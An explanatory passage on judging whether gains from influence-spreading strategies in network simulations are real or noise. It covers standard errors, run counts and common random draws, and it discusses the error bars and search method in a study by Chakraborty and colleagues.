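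Two strategies' averages can differ by luck when each comes from a limited number of runs. Suppose one strategy wins an average of 410 people and the other 400, over 50 runs each, and single runs have a standard deviation of 60. The difference has a standard error of 60 × √(2/50) = 12 people, so chance could easily produce a gain of 10. With about 300 runs each, the standard error would fall to about 5, and the gain would be two standard errors. Testing both strategies on the same random draws of the links usually requires fewer runs, because a lucky draw tends to help both.

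A result may also be noise if the winner changes when the program starts from a different random number, or if the table reports averages without error bars. The best of many tested strategies needs to be tested again on a fresh set of runs, as the best deviation does.

Some simulations have no noise of this kind. Chakraborty and colleagues calculate opinion shares directly from equations, so repeating the calculation for the same spending plan gives the same answer. But their search starts from a random plan and improves it in small steps, so a different start might lead to a different final plan. Their error bars for artificial networks are each based on 10 networks, but the Bitcoin result comes from a single network. Repeating the search on that network from many starting plans would show how much of the 3.3-point gain depends on the starting plan.
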